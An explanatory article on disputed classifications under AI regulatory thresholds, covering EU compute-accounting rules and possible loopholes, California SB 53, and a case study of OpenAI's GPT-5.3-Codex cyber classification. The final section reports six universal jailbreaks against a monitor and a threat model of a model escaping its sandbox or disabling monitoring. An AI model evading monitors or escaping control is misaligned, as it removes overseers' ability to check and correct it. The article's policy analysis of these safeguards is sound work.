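# Disputes over whether an AI system meets a regulatory threshold, and their effect on oversight

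## How AI rules use thresholds, and why classifications are disputed

A regulatory threshold is a test, in a law or a binding commitment, that decides whether a duty applies to a given system or company. Under many AI rules, a developer has to publish a safety plan or report serious accidents only if its model took more than a set amount of computing to train, can do something dangerous, or has reached the public. Classification is the decision about whether a particular system meets the threshold. Most classifications are routine. Disputed ones matter because a company whose system is classified as not meeting the threshold often owes the regulator nothing, including the information needed to check that classification.

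### Why legislators use thresholds

Regulatory thresholds are much older than AI. US businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from some federal record-keeping duties, and the Federal Reserve more closely supervises US banks with $250 billion or more in assets. Both examples come from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote for Governor Gavin Newsom after he vetoed a broader AI bill. The report defines a threshold as a simple decision rule in which regulators compare some quantity with a fixed value and give more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it.

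Legislators want thresholds, first, to confine the burden to the systems they think matter. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argued that only a few companies could carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a computing threshold set at that level would leave nearly everyone else alone. Legislators also want companies to know in advance whether a rule will apply to them. Developers plan training runs and set aside chips well ahead, so they can tell before training ends that a model will cross a computing threshold. EU legislators made this point in *Recital 112*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives this easy, if imperfect, early identification as the main reason such thresholds ended up in law.

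Risk rises gradually, but a threshold imposes legal duties all at once. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is not meaningfully safer than one trained with 1.01 × 10^26, yet California's law covers only the larger. If officials judged each model on its merits, regulation might follow risk more closely. However, officials would have to assess every model, and companies would not know whether the law covered them until an official had ruled.

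### Compute, capability and deployment

A compute threshold is based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The EU's threshold for general-purpose models is a tenth of that, 10^25 FLOP.

A capability threshold depends on what the model can do. For example, a developer might promise to add extra safeguards before releasing any model that can carry out a cyberattack unaided. A deployment threshold depends on whether, how or how widely people can use the system. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, puts its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

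Developers learn these quantities at different times. They can estimate compute before training starts, but they can test capabilities only once the model exists and count users only after release. Compute is available earliest but is the least informative about harm. *The California Report* found that training compute has limited power to predict risk, partly because it doesn't account for how a model spreads through the economy, and recommended it only as a first filter that is easy to apply. *Beyond Training* (2026) takes a similar view. Capability tests are more closely related to harm, but they can also miss risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general benchmarks.

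### The laws and the company frameworks

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, has two tracks, one of which covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 51*, a model enters the stricter category, "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training passes the compute threshold. The Commission can also designate a model by its own decision, and its AI Office enforces this part of the Act.

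The other track covers high-risk AI systems, mostly those for listed sensitive uses such as hiring or credit. It relies on self-classification, meaning that the provider first decides whether the high-risk rules apply to its own system. The analysis starts from the intended purpose the provider specifies, according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. Under *Article 6*, as the European Commission publishes it, a provider whose system is on the list may still conclude that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption is not available for systems that profile people. A provider that uses it documents its reasoning before the system goes on the market, registers the system in an EU database and gives the document to national authorities on request. Under the amended *Article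 6*, the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets thresholds for training compute and revenue. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to the statute's text in the online archive AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

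The revenue test determines which frontier developers have the heavier duties. Those below the threshold must still publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state, but the clause on fines names only large frontier developers. The threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million during drafting. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, attributes this and several other changes to opponents' concerns. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier laws, which *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, compares with California's. California still has choices to make about how to implement SB 53, which are the subject of *Trust but Verify*, a report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026).

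A safety framework is a developer's published document stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how all three require stronger security and tighter limits on release when a model reaches certain capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such thresholds, High and Critical. Developers first wrote these frameworks voluntarily, but California's SB 53 now requires every large frontier developer to write, publish and follow one, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not prescribe standards or methods (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*), but a company must follow the ones it sets. Each company therefore defines its own capability thresholds and tests its own models against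 them.

### Four sources of disagreement

An invented example helps distinguish the sources of disagreement. A company called Harrow, with $2 billion in revenue, has trained a model called Tern. By Harrow's count, the training used 9.5 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold in California's SB 53, and the company publishes nothing under that law.

A critic might accept that count but dispute what the threshold means. Before training began, Harrow had an older model write millions of practice problems for Tern to learn from, which took another 1 × 10^25 operations. If training compute includes the work of making the training data, Tern's total is 1.05 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. The statute mentions fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but not making data. *The California Report* had already listed synthetic data among the things that complicate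 the accounting. Measurement cannot resolve this dispute, so somebody has to decide whether the statute's wording covers making training data.

Suppose instead that everyone agrees on what counts. They may still disagree on how to measure it. One common estimate of training compute works from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds of training × share of peak speed achieved

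Suppose Tern's training ran for 58 days on 50,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second. At full speed that comes to about 2.5 × 10^26 operations, but real training runs are well below that speed. If Harrow's engineers estimate that the chips averaged 38 percent of peak speed, the total is 9.5 × 10^25. At 42 percent it is 1.05 × 10^26, so a difference of four percentage points in an engineering estimate decides whether the law applies. Classifications under capability thresholds probably depend even more on such judgments, since a model's score on a hacking test depends on the tools, time and instructions that the testers give it. *The California Report* left open which risk evaluations are trustworthy enough to use.

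Harrow has its own logs, but outsiders don't know the number of chips, the days or the share, and agreeing on a method won't supply those facts. Outsiders are often in this position. When Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025 that only a few models exceeded SB 53's compute threshold, they were relying on outside analysts' estimates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all depended on compute figures that companies report about themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. Compared with compute, capability tends to be harder for a company to measure but easier for outsiders to check, because other researchers can sometimes rerun the test.

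If Harrow's logs leaked and showed 1.05 × 10^26 operations, just above SB 53's threshold of 10^26, Harrow could still insist that the law doesn't cover it. No official has the power to declare in advance that a given model is a frontier model, and only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty. An earlier draft of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators replaced that power with an annual report in which the Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions. A watchdog group that had read the leaked logs could write to the Attorney General, but would have to wait for that office to act.

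In Europe, the uncertainty would more likely be about which authority supervises the system. If Harrow builds a hiring tool on Tern, the AI Office generally supervises it, but if an unrelated firm builds the same tool, a national authority does. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act in July 2026, established this division, with several exceptions.

Real disputes tend to mix these sources, which can help the company. If only Harrow knows how much computing went into the practice problems, it can prolong an argument about the meaning of "training", because nobody else can show that the answer would change Tern's status.

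### The two errors and who pays for them

A system is wrongly left out if the rule, properly read, covers it but the duties are not applied, and wrongly included if the duties are applied to it although the rule does not cover it. Both are mistakes in applying a threshold, which is a separate problem from setting the threshold in the wrong place. Singer and Phillips-Robins give an example of a misplaced threshold. In late 2025, the models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell below SB 53's compute threshold, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Leaving them out was the correct classification, even if the threshold should be set differently.

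The two errors harm different people. When a system is wrongly left out, the public bears the risk that the duties were meant to reduce, and rivals that classified themselves honestly pay for compliance that the company avoids. When a system is wrongly included, the company loses staff time and faces delays, and its customers may wait longer for a product that needed no special treatment. EU legislators amended the Act to address this second problem. They judged the old definition of a "safety component", one of the routes into the high-risk category, so unclear that it risked drawing in systems beyond what the risks justified. The new definition excludes AI whose only function is, for example, convenience or user assistance.

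A company that a rule wrongly covers knows roughly how much it is paying to comply and can hire lawyers, while people exposed to a wrongly excluded system seldom learn that anyone classified it. Rules are therefore likely to drift toward leaving systems out, and SB 53's history fits this pattern. Almost all the changes that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists narrow the law. They include the higher revenue threshold, the loss of mandatory independent audits and a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Some may well have been sensible, since one of the bill's stated aims was to spare smaller companies, but most of the pressure was to narrow the law.

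### Why delay helps the company

While a classification is disputed, the company's own classification usually applies, so a company that benefits from it has no reason to hurry. Under Article 80 of the AI Act, a national authority must first have sufficient reason to think that a provider has wrongly labelled its system as not high-risk. The authority then evaluates the system and, if it finds that the system is high-risk, orders the provider to comply within a period that the authority may set. The provider faces fines if it misses that deadline, or if the authority establishes that it chose the wrong label to escape the requirements. A provider that made an honest mistake and complies when ordered to appears to keep whatever it saved by not complying earlier. AI developers also replace their models quickly, so a dispute that lasts a year can end after the system has already been replaced.

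The effect is larger where self-classification is the only step. *The California Report* warned, based on experience in New York, that a policy may fail through "widespread null compliance" if the regulated company alone determines whether it is in scope. SB 53 is exposed to this problem because it has no register of frontier developers and does not require companies to notify the state when they cross the threshold. A company that believes it is just under 10^26 operations files nothing, as does a company far below that level.

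Legislators can instead presume that a system is covered until its developer shows otherwise. A developer whose general-purpose model crosses the EU's compute threshold should notify the AI Office within two weeks, and may then try to show that its model is an exception. This presumption gives the developer less to gain from prolonging the dispute, but it is triggered by a compute figure that the developer supplies.

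To judge how a dispute affected oversight, readers need to know what the parties contested, who had the power to decide, which duties went unmet in the meantime and how the matter ended. The unmet duties are the easiest to miss, because a company's eventual agreement to comply can look like a win for the regulator even if nobody filed a report or checked a safeguard for a year.

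## The EU's compute threshold for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations presents systemic risk, so a company that disputes this classification has to follow the stricter rules during the dispute. For models near the threshold, however, the compute figure depends heavily on what the provider counts.

### From notification to decision

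Legally, a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Compute is only evidence of such capabilities. The provider of a model in this category must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how officials apply the threshold. The Commission bases its enforcement on them, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

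Under the guidelines, a provider estimates a model's total compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, so officials can learn of a model long before its release. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider keeps tracking the model's compute during training and after release, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the total has passed or will pass the threshold. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and describes how the provider reached it.

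When notifying the European Commission, the provider may argue that its model is an exception. *Article 52* requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model's specific characteristics keep it from presenting systemic risk. The most promising argument is probably that the model is not among the most advanced. A provider can support this argument with benchmark results, or with forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and the Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. Adding safeguards to a dangerous model doesn't exempt it, because doing so is part of what the stricter rules require.

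Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision and hears its reply. The duties apply unless and until the Commission informs the provider that it accepts the arguments. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so a delay burdens the provider rather than the public. The Commission can reverse an acceptance if the facts change or the provider's information was misleading.

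A provider may also fail to notify the Commission that its model meets the condition. If the Commission finds out, it can designate the model as posing systemic risk, and the provider's duties then apply from the date the model met the condition. The provider may also face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act treats honest mistakes about high-risk systems more leniently.

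The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold but has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria include the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. The Commission adds in its published answers on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Designations aren't retroactive, so the provider's duties start when it learns of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

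The designation power matters because a model can belong in the category without anyone having to report it. Under Article 51, high-impact capabilities are enough to qualify a model, whatever its compute. But the Commission has yet to specify benchmarks for those capabilities, and under the guidelines only compute, or the modification of a model already in the category, triggers the duty to notify. Officials therefore have to identify for themselves any highly capable models below the compute threshold.

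### What a provider has to count

The invented company Harrow, whose model Tern was close to California's threshold, can also show how the European count works. Suppose Harrow trains a smaller model called Wren. For large language models of the standard design, the European Commission accepts a common approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it is trained on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to correct the parameters.

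Wren has several hundred billion parameters but uses only 100 billion of them, its "active" parameters, for any one token. The Commission gives the formula for models that use all their parameters every time. For a model like Wren, the active number is the one that reflects the work done. Harrow trains Wren on 16 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.6 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^24

That is 4 percent below the threshold. Harrow then uses Wren to generate 4 trillion tokens of answers to a large set of mathematics and programming problems, and trains Wren on the best tenth of the answers. Generation takes only two operations per parameter for each token, because it doesn't adjust Wren's parameters. The extra work adds roughly a tenth to the total, and whether Wren crosses the threshold depends on how much of that work Harrow counts.

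| What Harrow includes | Added operations | Running total | Against 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 9.6 × 10^24 | 9.60 × 10^24 | Below |
| Training on the answers it kept | 2.4 × 10^23 | 9.84 × 10^24 | Below |
| Generating the answers it kept | 0.8 × 10^23 | 9.92 × 10^24 | Below |
| Generating the answers it discarded | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.06 × 10^25 | Above |

Under the guidelines, Harrow has to include all four because, as a general rule, providers must count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. For synthetic data that is not public, this includes the compute used to generate discarded samples, since Harrow could not have picked the best tenth without generating the rest. The European rule is much clearer than California's on this point.

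It also has exceptions that a company could use. Providers need not count the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. Read literally, this exception would let Harrow post all 4 trillion tokens online, subtract the compute used to generate them and report 9.84 × 10^24 FLOP, without any change to Wren itself.

Several other kinds of work are exempt, including safety testing, failed experiments and the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during later training. The exemption for distillation may matter most. In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger "parent" model, and the guidelines don't count the compute used to train the parent. A distilled model can therefore be much more capable than its compute total suggests.

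A provider's estimate also only has to be accurate, in its own best judgment, to within 30 percent. If Harrow honestly estimates 9.6 × 10^24, the true figure could be as high as 1.25 × 10^25. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could be on the wrong side of the threshold and still meet the standard. Some tolerance is reasonable, since providers make their estimates before training is complete. But the duty to notify depends on the estimate, so a provider whose honest estimate falls just below the threshold doesn't have to notify the Commission, even if the true figure is above it. The guidelines expect the provider to document its assumptions, but it has no reason to share them unless officials ask.

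### What outsiders can work out

Suppose an analyst outside Harrow can estimate training compute to within a factor of two. Wren's true total is 1.06 × 10^25, so the estimate could be anywhere from 5.3 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^25. The analyst could not tell which side of the threshold Wren is on without reducing the error to below about 6 percent. With a factor-of-two error, outsiders can classify a model only if their estimate is below 5 × 10^24 or above 2 × 10^25.

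When a developer publishes little, estimates of a model's training compute are typically off by roughly a factor of two. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind notable models, uses the number of parameters and tokens, or details of the hardware, where it can get them. Otherwise it often infers compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose totals it already had, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. For Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 floating-point operations when the true total was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have put the model on the wrong side of the EU's 10^25 threshold.

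Epoch's list has 33 models at or above 10^25 operations, the newest from about mid-2025. Five of these have low-precision estimates below 2 × 10^25, and another eight have no figure. Epoch included those eight because of how well they performed and how much hardware their developers had. It also named 22 models that it thinks are below the threshold, though it cannot be sure. Uncertain cases are therefore a large share of these models.

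Other models are easy to classify. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25, which is also Epoch's estimate. Even if that were twice the true figure, the model would be well above the threshold. Meta has no immediate duties for this model, however, because providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

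DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is just as clearly below the threshold. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24. An analyst who used all 671 billion would get 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the threshold. Yet on many benchmarks DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Epoch estimates took more than ten times as much compute to train. If DeepSeek-V3 belonged in the stricter category in 2024, the Commission would have had to designate it, because its compute was too low to put it there.

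Outsiders can be confident about whether Llama and DeepSeek-V3 meet the threshold partly because both developers disclosed the inputs to the formula. A company whose model is near the threshold has little reason to disclose them, since doing so could only help others challenge its classification.

### Smaller models and modified models

The Act's basic duties for general-purpose models, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy, apply to models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. The Commission also uses compute to identify these models. It treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The consultation draft had suggested 10^22, according to a comparison of the two versions in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission says it raised the figure because some of the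 small models on which it had based the first proposal came from academic groups and nonprofits that trained them only for research.

This lower threshold is weaker than the one for systemic risk, because a model's capabilities take precedence over its training compute, whether it falls above or below the threshold. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, and one trained with less than 10^23 is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

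A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A company could therefore use more than 10^25 operations to retrain Llama, enough to put a new model in the stricter category, without meeting the test. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would meet it and said the rule was mainly for the future.

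If a company cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which for a model with systemic risk is 3.3 × 10^24. As a result, a company modifying a closed model of Llama's size would become a provider after about a quarter as much training as one modifying Llama, simply because the closed model's developer kept its figures secret.

The one-third rule also leaves a gap just above the threshold. Suppose Harrow had stopped after the main training run, at 9.6 × 10^24 operations, and released Wren for anyone to download. An unrelated company then generates the practice answers and trains Wren on them, using the same 1.04 × 10^24 operations. That is about 11 percent of the original compute, so the company does not become a provider under the one-third test, and Harrow's total has not changed. Wren would enter the stricter category if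 Harrow did this work, but when an unrelated company does it, neither company falls under the stricter rules. Harrow could not avoid those rules by hiring the other company, because the Commission counts work done on a provider's behalf as the provider's own. The Commission could also decide that the modification was significant despite its size, since the one-third test is only indicative.

### Whether the threshold is out of date

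The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing. By mid-2025, Epoch AI's list already included models from a dozen developers, though some of those models may never have reached the European market. Epoch separately projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

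*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The argument for raising it follows from the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models. Under a fixed compute threshold, more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier will be presumed to have such capabilities. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train, more than 40 times Wren's total, so it would be strange to call Wren one of the most advanced models because of its compute.

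The argument against raising the threshold is that a model doesn't become safer when better ones appear. If a model could help someone plan a serious attack in 2024, it can still do so in 2027. Developers have also learned to get more capability out of each operation, as DeepSeek-V3 showed, so a new model trained with 10^25 operations is likely to be more capable than GPT-4, which Epoch estimates used 2.1 × 10^25. Someone who cares about absolute capability might reasonably want a lower threshold.

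The disagreement is therefore partly about whether systemic risk is relative to the frontier, as the Commission believes. Its 2024 answers allowed for "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models", which presumably means that defenses improve as people get used to a given level of capability. That seems plausible for risks such as AI-written spam, but less so for help with biological weapons, where defenses may take many years to build. Article 51 supports the relative view, since it requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art". But it also requires the Commission to consider algorithmic improvement, which is the best reason for lowering the threshold.

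A different objection is that compute is a poor proxy at any level. The European Commission partly concedes this in its guidelines, where it calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most suitable basis for a criterion at present, because it combines model size and data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. That passage is about the 10^23 threshold. The Commission defends the 10^25 threshold less fully, mostly repeating the legislators' view that compute is relevant to identifying high-impact capabilities. The same concession ought to apply there, though, since DeepSeek-V3 is a counterexample to the 10^25 threshold and not the 10^23 one.

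Raising the threshold would spare companies like Harrow, but it would not reduce the number of uncertain cases for long. With a threshold of 10^26 and a factor-of-two error, outsiders could not classify models with estimates between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. On Epoch's list, that range includes OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. These disputes would be worse in one respect, because they would involve some of the most capable models of their time, whose developers publish very little about training.

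The right to rebut gives the Commission another way to deal with an aging threshold. Harrow could notify the Commission, show that Wren's benchmark scores are far behind the leaders' and ask for an exception. Officials would still know about every model above 10^25, but some of those models would be exempt from the full duties. This would add to the AI Office's workload, because tens of providers might make the same argument and the office would have to assess each model separately.

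The Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarized an internal note seen by the news service MLex. The note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, so a replacement for compute as the measure is probably further off than a new threshold number. As of April, the Commission had not committed to an update, Bertuzzi reported. The official text of Article 51 as of 27 July 2026, which includes that month's amendments to the Act, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

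### Decisions so far

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to designate models and rule on rebuttals since then. It could not fine providers until a year later, so a provider that failed to make a required notification during that year was breaking the law but faced no immediate fine. The Commission did warn that it would enforce all the obligations from August 2026.

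Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published one or announced any designation. Officials evidently have a working list. When the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, it asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

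Most of the largest developers probably have no interest in disputing their classification. Their models are far above the threshold, and most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice on how to meet the duties, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Disputes are more likely over models like Wren, and the public may not hear of them. Article 52 does not oblige the Commission to publish notifications, rebuttals or its reasons for accepting a rebuttal. If a provider won an exception, the only public sign would be its model's absence from a list, and that list does not seem to exist yet.

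The missing list also causes a practical problem for companies that modify other people's models. If they cannot estimate the original model's compute, their threshold is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. A company planning to use 10^23 operations would become a provider, with new duties, only if the original model does not have systemic risk, and at present the company has to ask the original developer whether it does.

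## GPT-5.3-Codex and California's SB 53

In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by not following a rule OpenAI had written for itself. OpenAI had already classified its new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as over a capability threshold, but the two sides disagreed about which safeguards that classification required.

### The first model at the High level in cybersecurity

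OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, sets High and Critical thresholds in three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

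OpenAI requires several safeguards at this level. It has to secure the model itself, for instance by strictly limiting who can access it. Before releasing the model, it has to guard against misuse by customers. Before using the model on a large scale inside the company, it has to guard against misalignment, meaning that the model acts against its developers' wishes.

OpenAI expected to reach the threshold soon. On a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In December, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High risk level.

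OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software with little supervision, on 5 February 2026. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), describes three cybersecurity tests. The model did as well as its predecessor on professional-level hacking puzzles. It scored 90 percent on finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, up from its predecessor's 87 percent. The largest gain was in simulated attacks on whole networks, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios and its predecessor completed 8. A scenario counted as complete if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

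No earlier OpenAI model had passed all three tests, but OpenAI considers passing them necessary but not sufficient for High. One reason is that the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice and interrupt an attack. The security company Irregular also tested the model on a harder set of multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of them. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model was High, but would treat it as High because it could not rule that out.

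The classification was precautionary, and OpenAI had some freedom not to make it. Under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, can ask for more research when test results are inconclusive. If OpenAI had kept the model below High during that research, the accusation would have had little basis.

OpenAI did add safeguards against misuse. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, ran an automated monitor over prompts and answers, and required frequent users of the riskier features to verify their identity. Testers working on the monitor found six universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that consistently get past a safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute built another in about 10 hours. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable. Its framework allowed this because it only requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Outsiders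 would find it hard to prove that a company had broken such a loose standard. The misalignment requirement was a more specific promise that they could check.

### Two readings of one requirement

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber capability without putting the misalignment safeguards in place (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 2026). OpenAI had already said in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were meant only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

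The relevant passages point in different directions:

| Passage | Wording | Whose reading it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, safeguards for High cybersecurity | Safeguards against misalignment are required "for large-scale internal deployment" | The critics' |
| Framework, risks of High cybersecurity | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model could bypass OpenAI's controls | OpenAI's |
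| Framework, entry on long-range autonomy | For a model that is High or Critical in any field, "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report" | Either |
| Framework, appendix on misalignment | Autonomy tests "show the model cannot act autonomously" (one way to justify deployment) | The critics' |
| System card, note on wording | Safeguards "are needed when High cyber capability occurs 'in conjunction with' long-range autonomy" | OpenAI's |

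The critics relied on the list of safeguards, which has a condition about the scale of internal use but none about autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The blogger thezvi agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*.

OpenAI's reading relies on the description of risks next to that list. A model with strong hacking skills endangers its developer mainly if it can also act alone long enough to escape a sandbox or disable monitoring, and the framework mentions autonomy in that context. It would be reasonable to require the safeguards only when the danger they address is present.

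The separate entry on long-range autonomy ties misalignment safeguards to autonomy in all three fields. This seems to help OpenAI, but the critics' reading better explains why the framework contains both this entry and the cybersecurity requirement. On their reading, a High cyber model always needs these safeguards, while a High biology model needs them only if it is also autonomous. On OpenAI's reading, the cybersecurity requirement mostly repeats the separate entry. The comparison favors the critics, though not decisively, because the framework lists the entry only as a "potential response".

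OpenAI's best evidence that the wording was ambiguous is a blog post from April 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the company as "very untrustworthy on AI safety", so it is unlikely to be biased in OpenAI's favor. Yet it said that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards, and that autonomy might turn out to be the crucial condition. The wording was therefore already ambiguous ten months before February 2026, and OpenAI could have fixed it in that time.

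The critics' reading fits the text somewhat better, but the two readings differ less than the argument suggested. Even if the requirement applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, the appendix would let OpenAI meet it by showing that the model could not carry out tasks autonomously. Under the critics' reading, OpenAI would need that evidence before using the model widely, whereas under its own reading it would not have to do anything until it concluded that the model was autonomous.

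The requirement also applies to large-scale internal deployment, a point that the public argument over the model's release tended to obscure. Any breach would have started when OpenAI's staff began using the model widely, which was probably before customers could use it. OpenAI's developers have said the Codex team used early versions to debug the model's training and manage its deployment. The framework does not define "large-scale", but OpenAI does not appear to have argued that its internal use was too small to qualify.

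### Whether the model lacked autonomy

OpenAI's spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities", based on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI had admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and no settled threshold for it.

The only proxy test OpenAI named in this context was TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks through a computer's command line. On version 2.0, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3 percent, against 64 percent for its predecessor and 65.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to thezvi. OpenAI did not publish a score that would have led it to conclude that the model had the ability in question. A test on which the model clearly beat a leading rival is weak evidence that it lacked that ability. The Midas Project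 made a similar point about the predecessor, which it said had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

Other evidence in the OpenAI system card is mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed the model making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI thought the network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But Irregular found that the model often gave up or asked for hints before solving a challenge, contrary to its instructions, and the testers had to restart it. A model that needs restarting is less likely to run a long attack alone, though a simple script could restart it.

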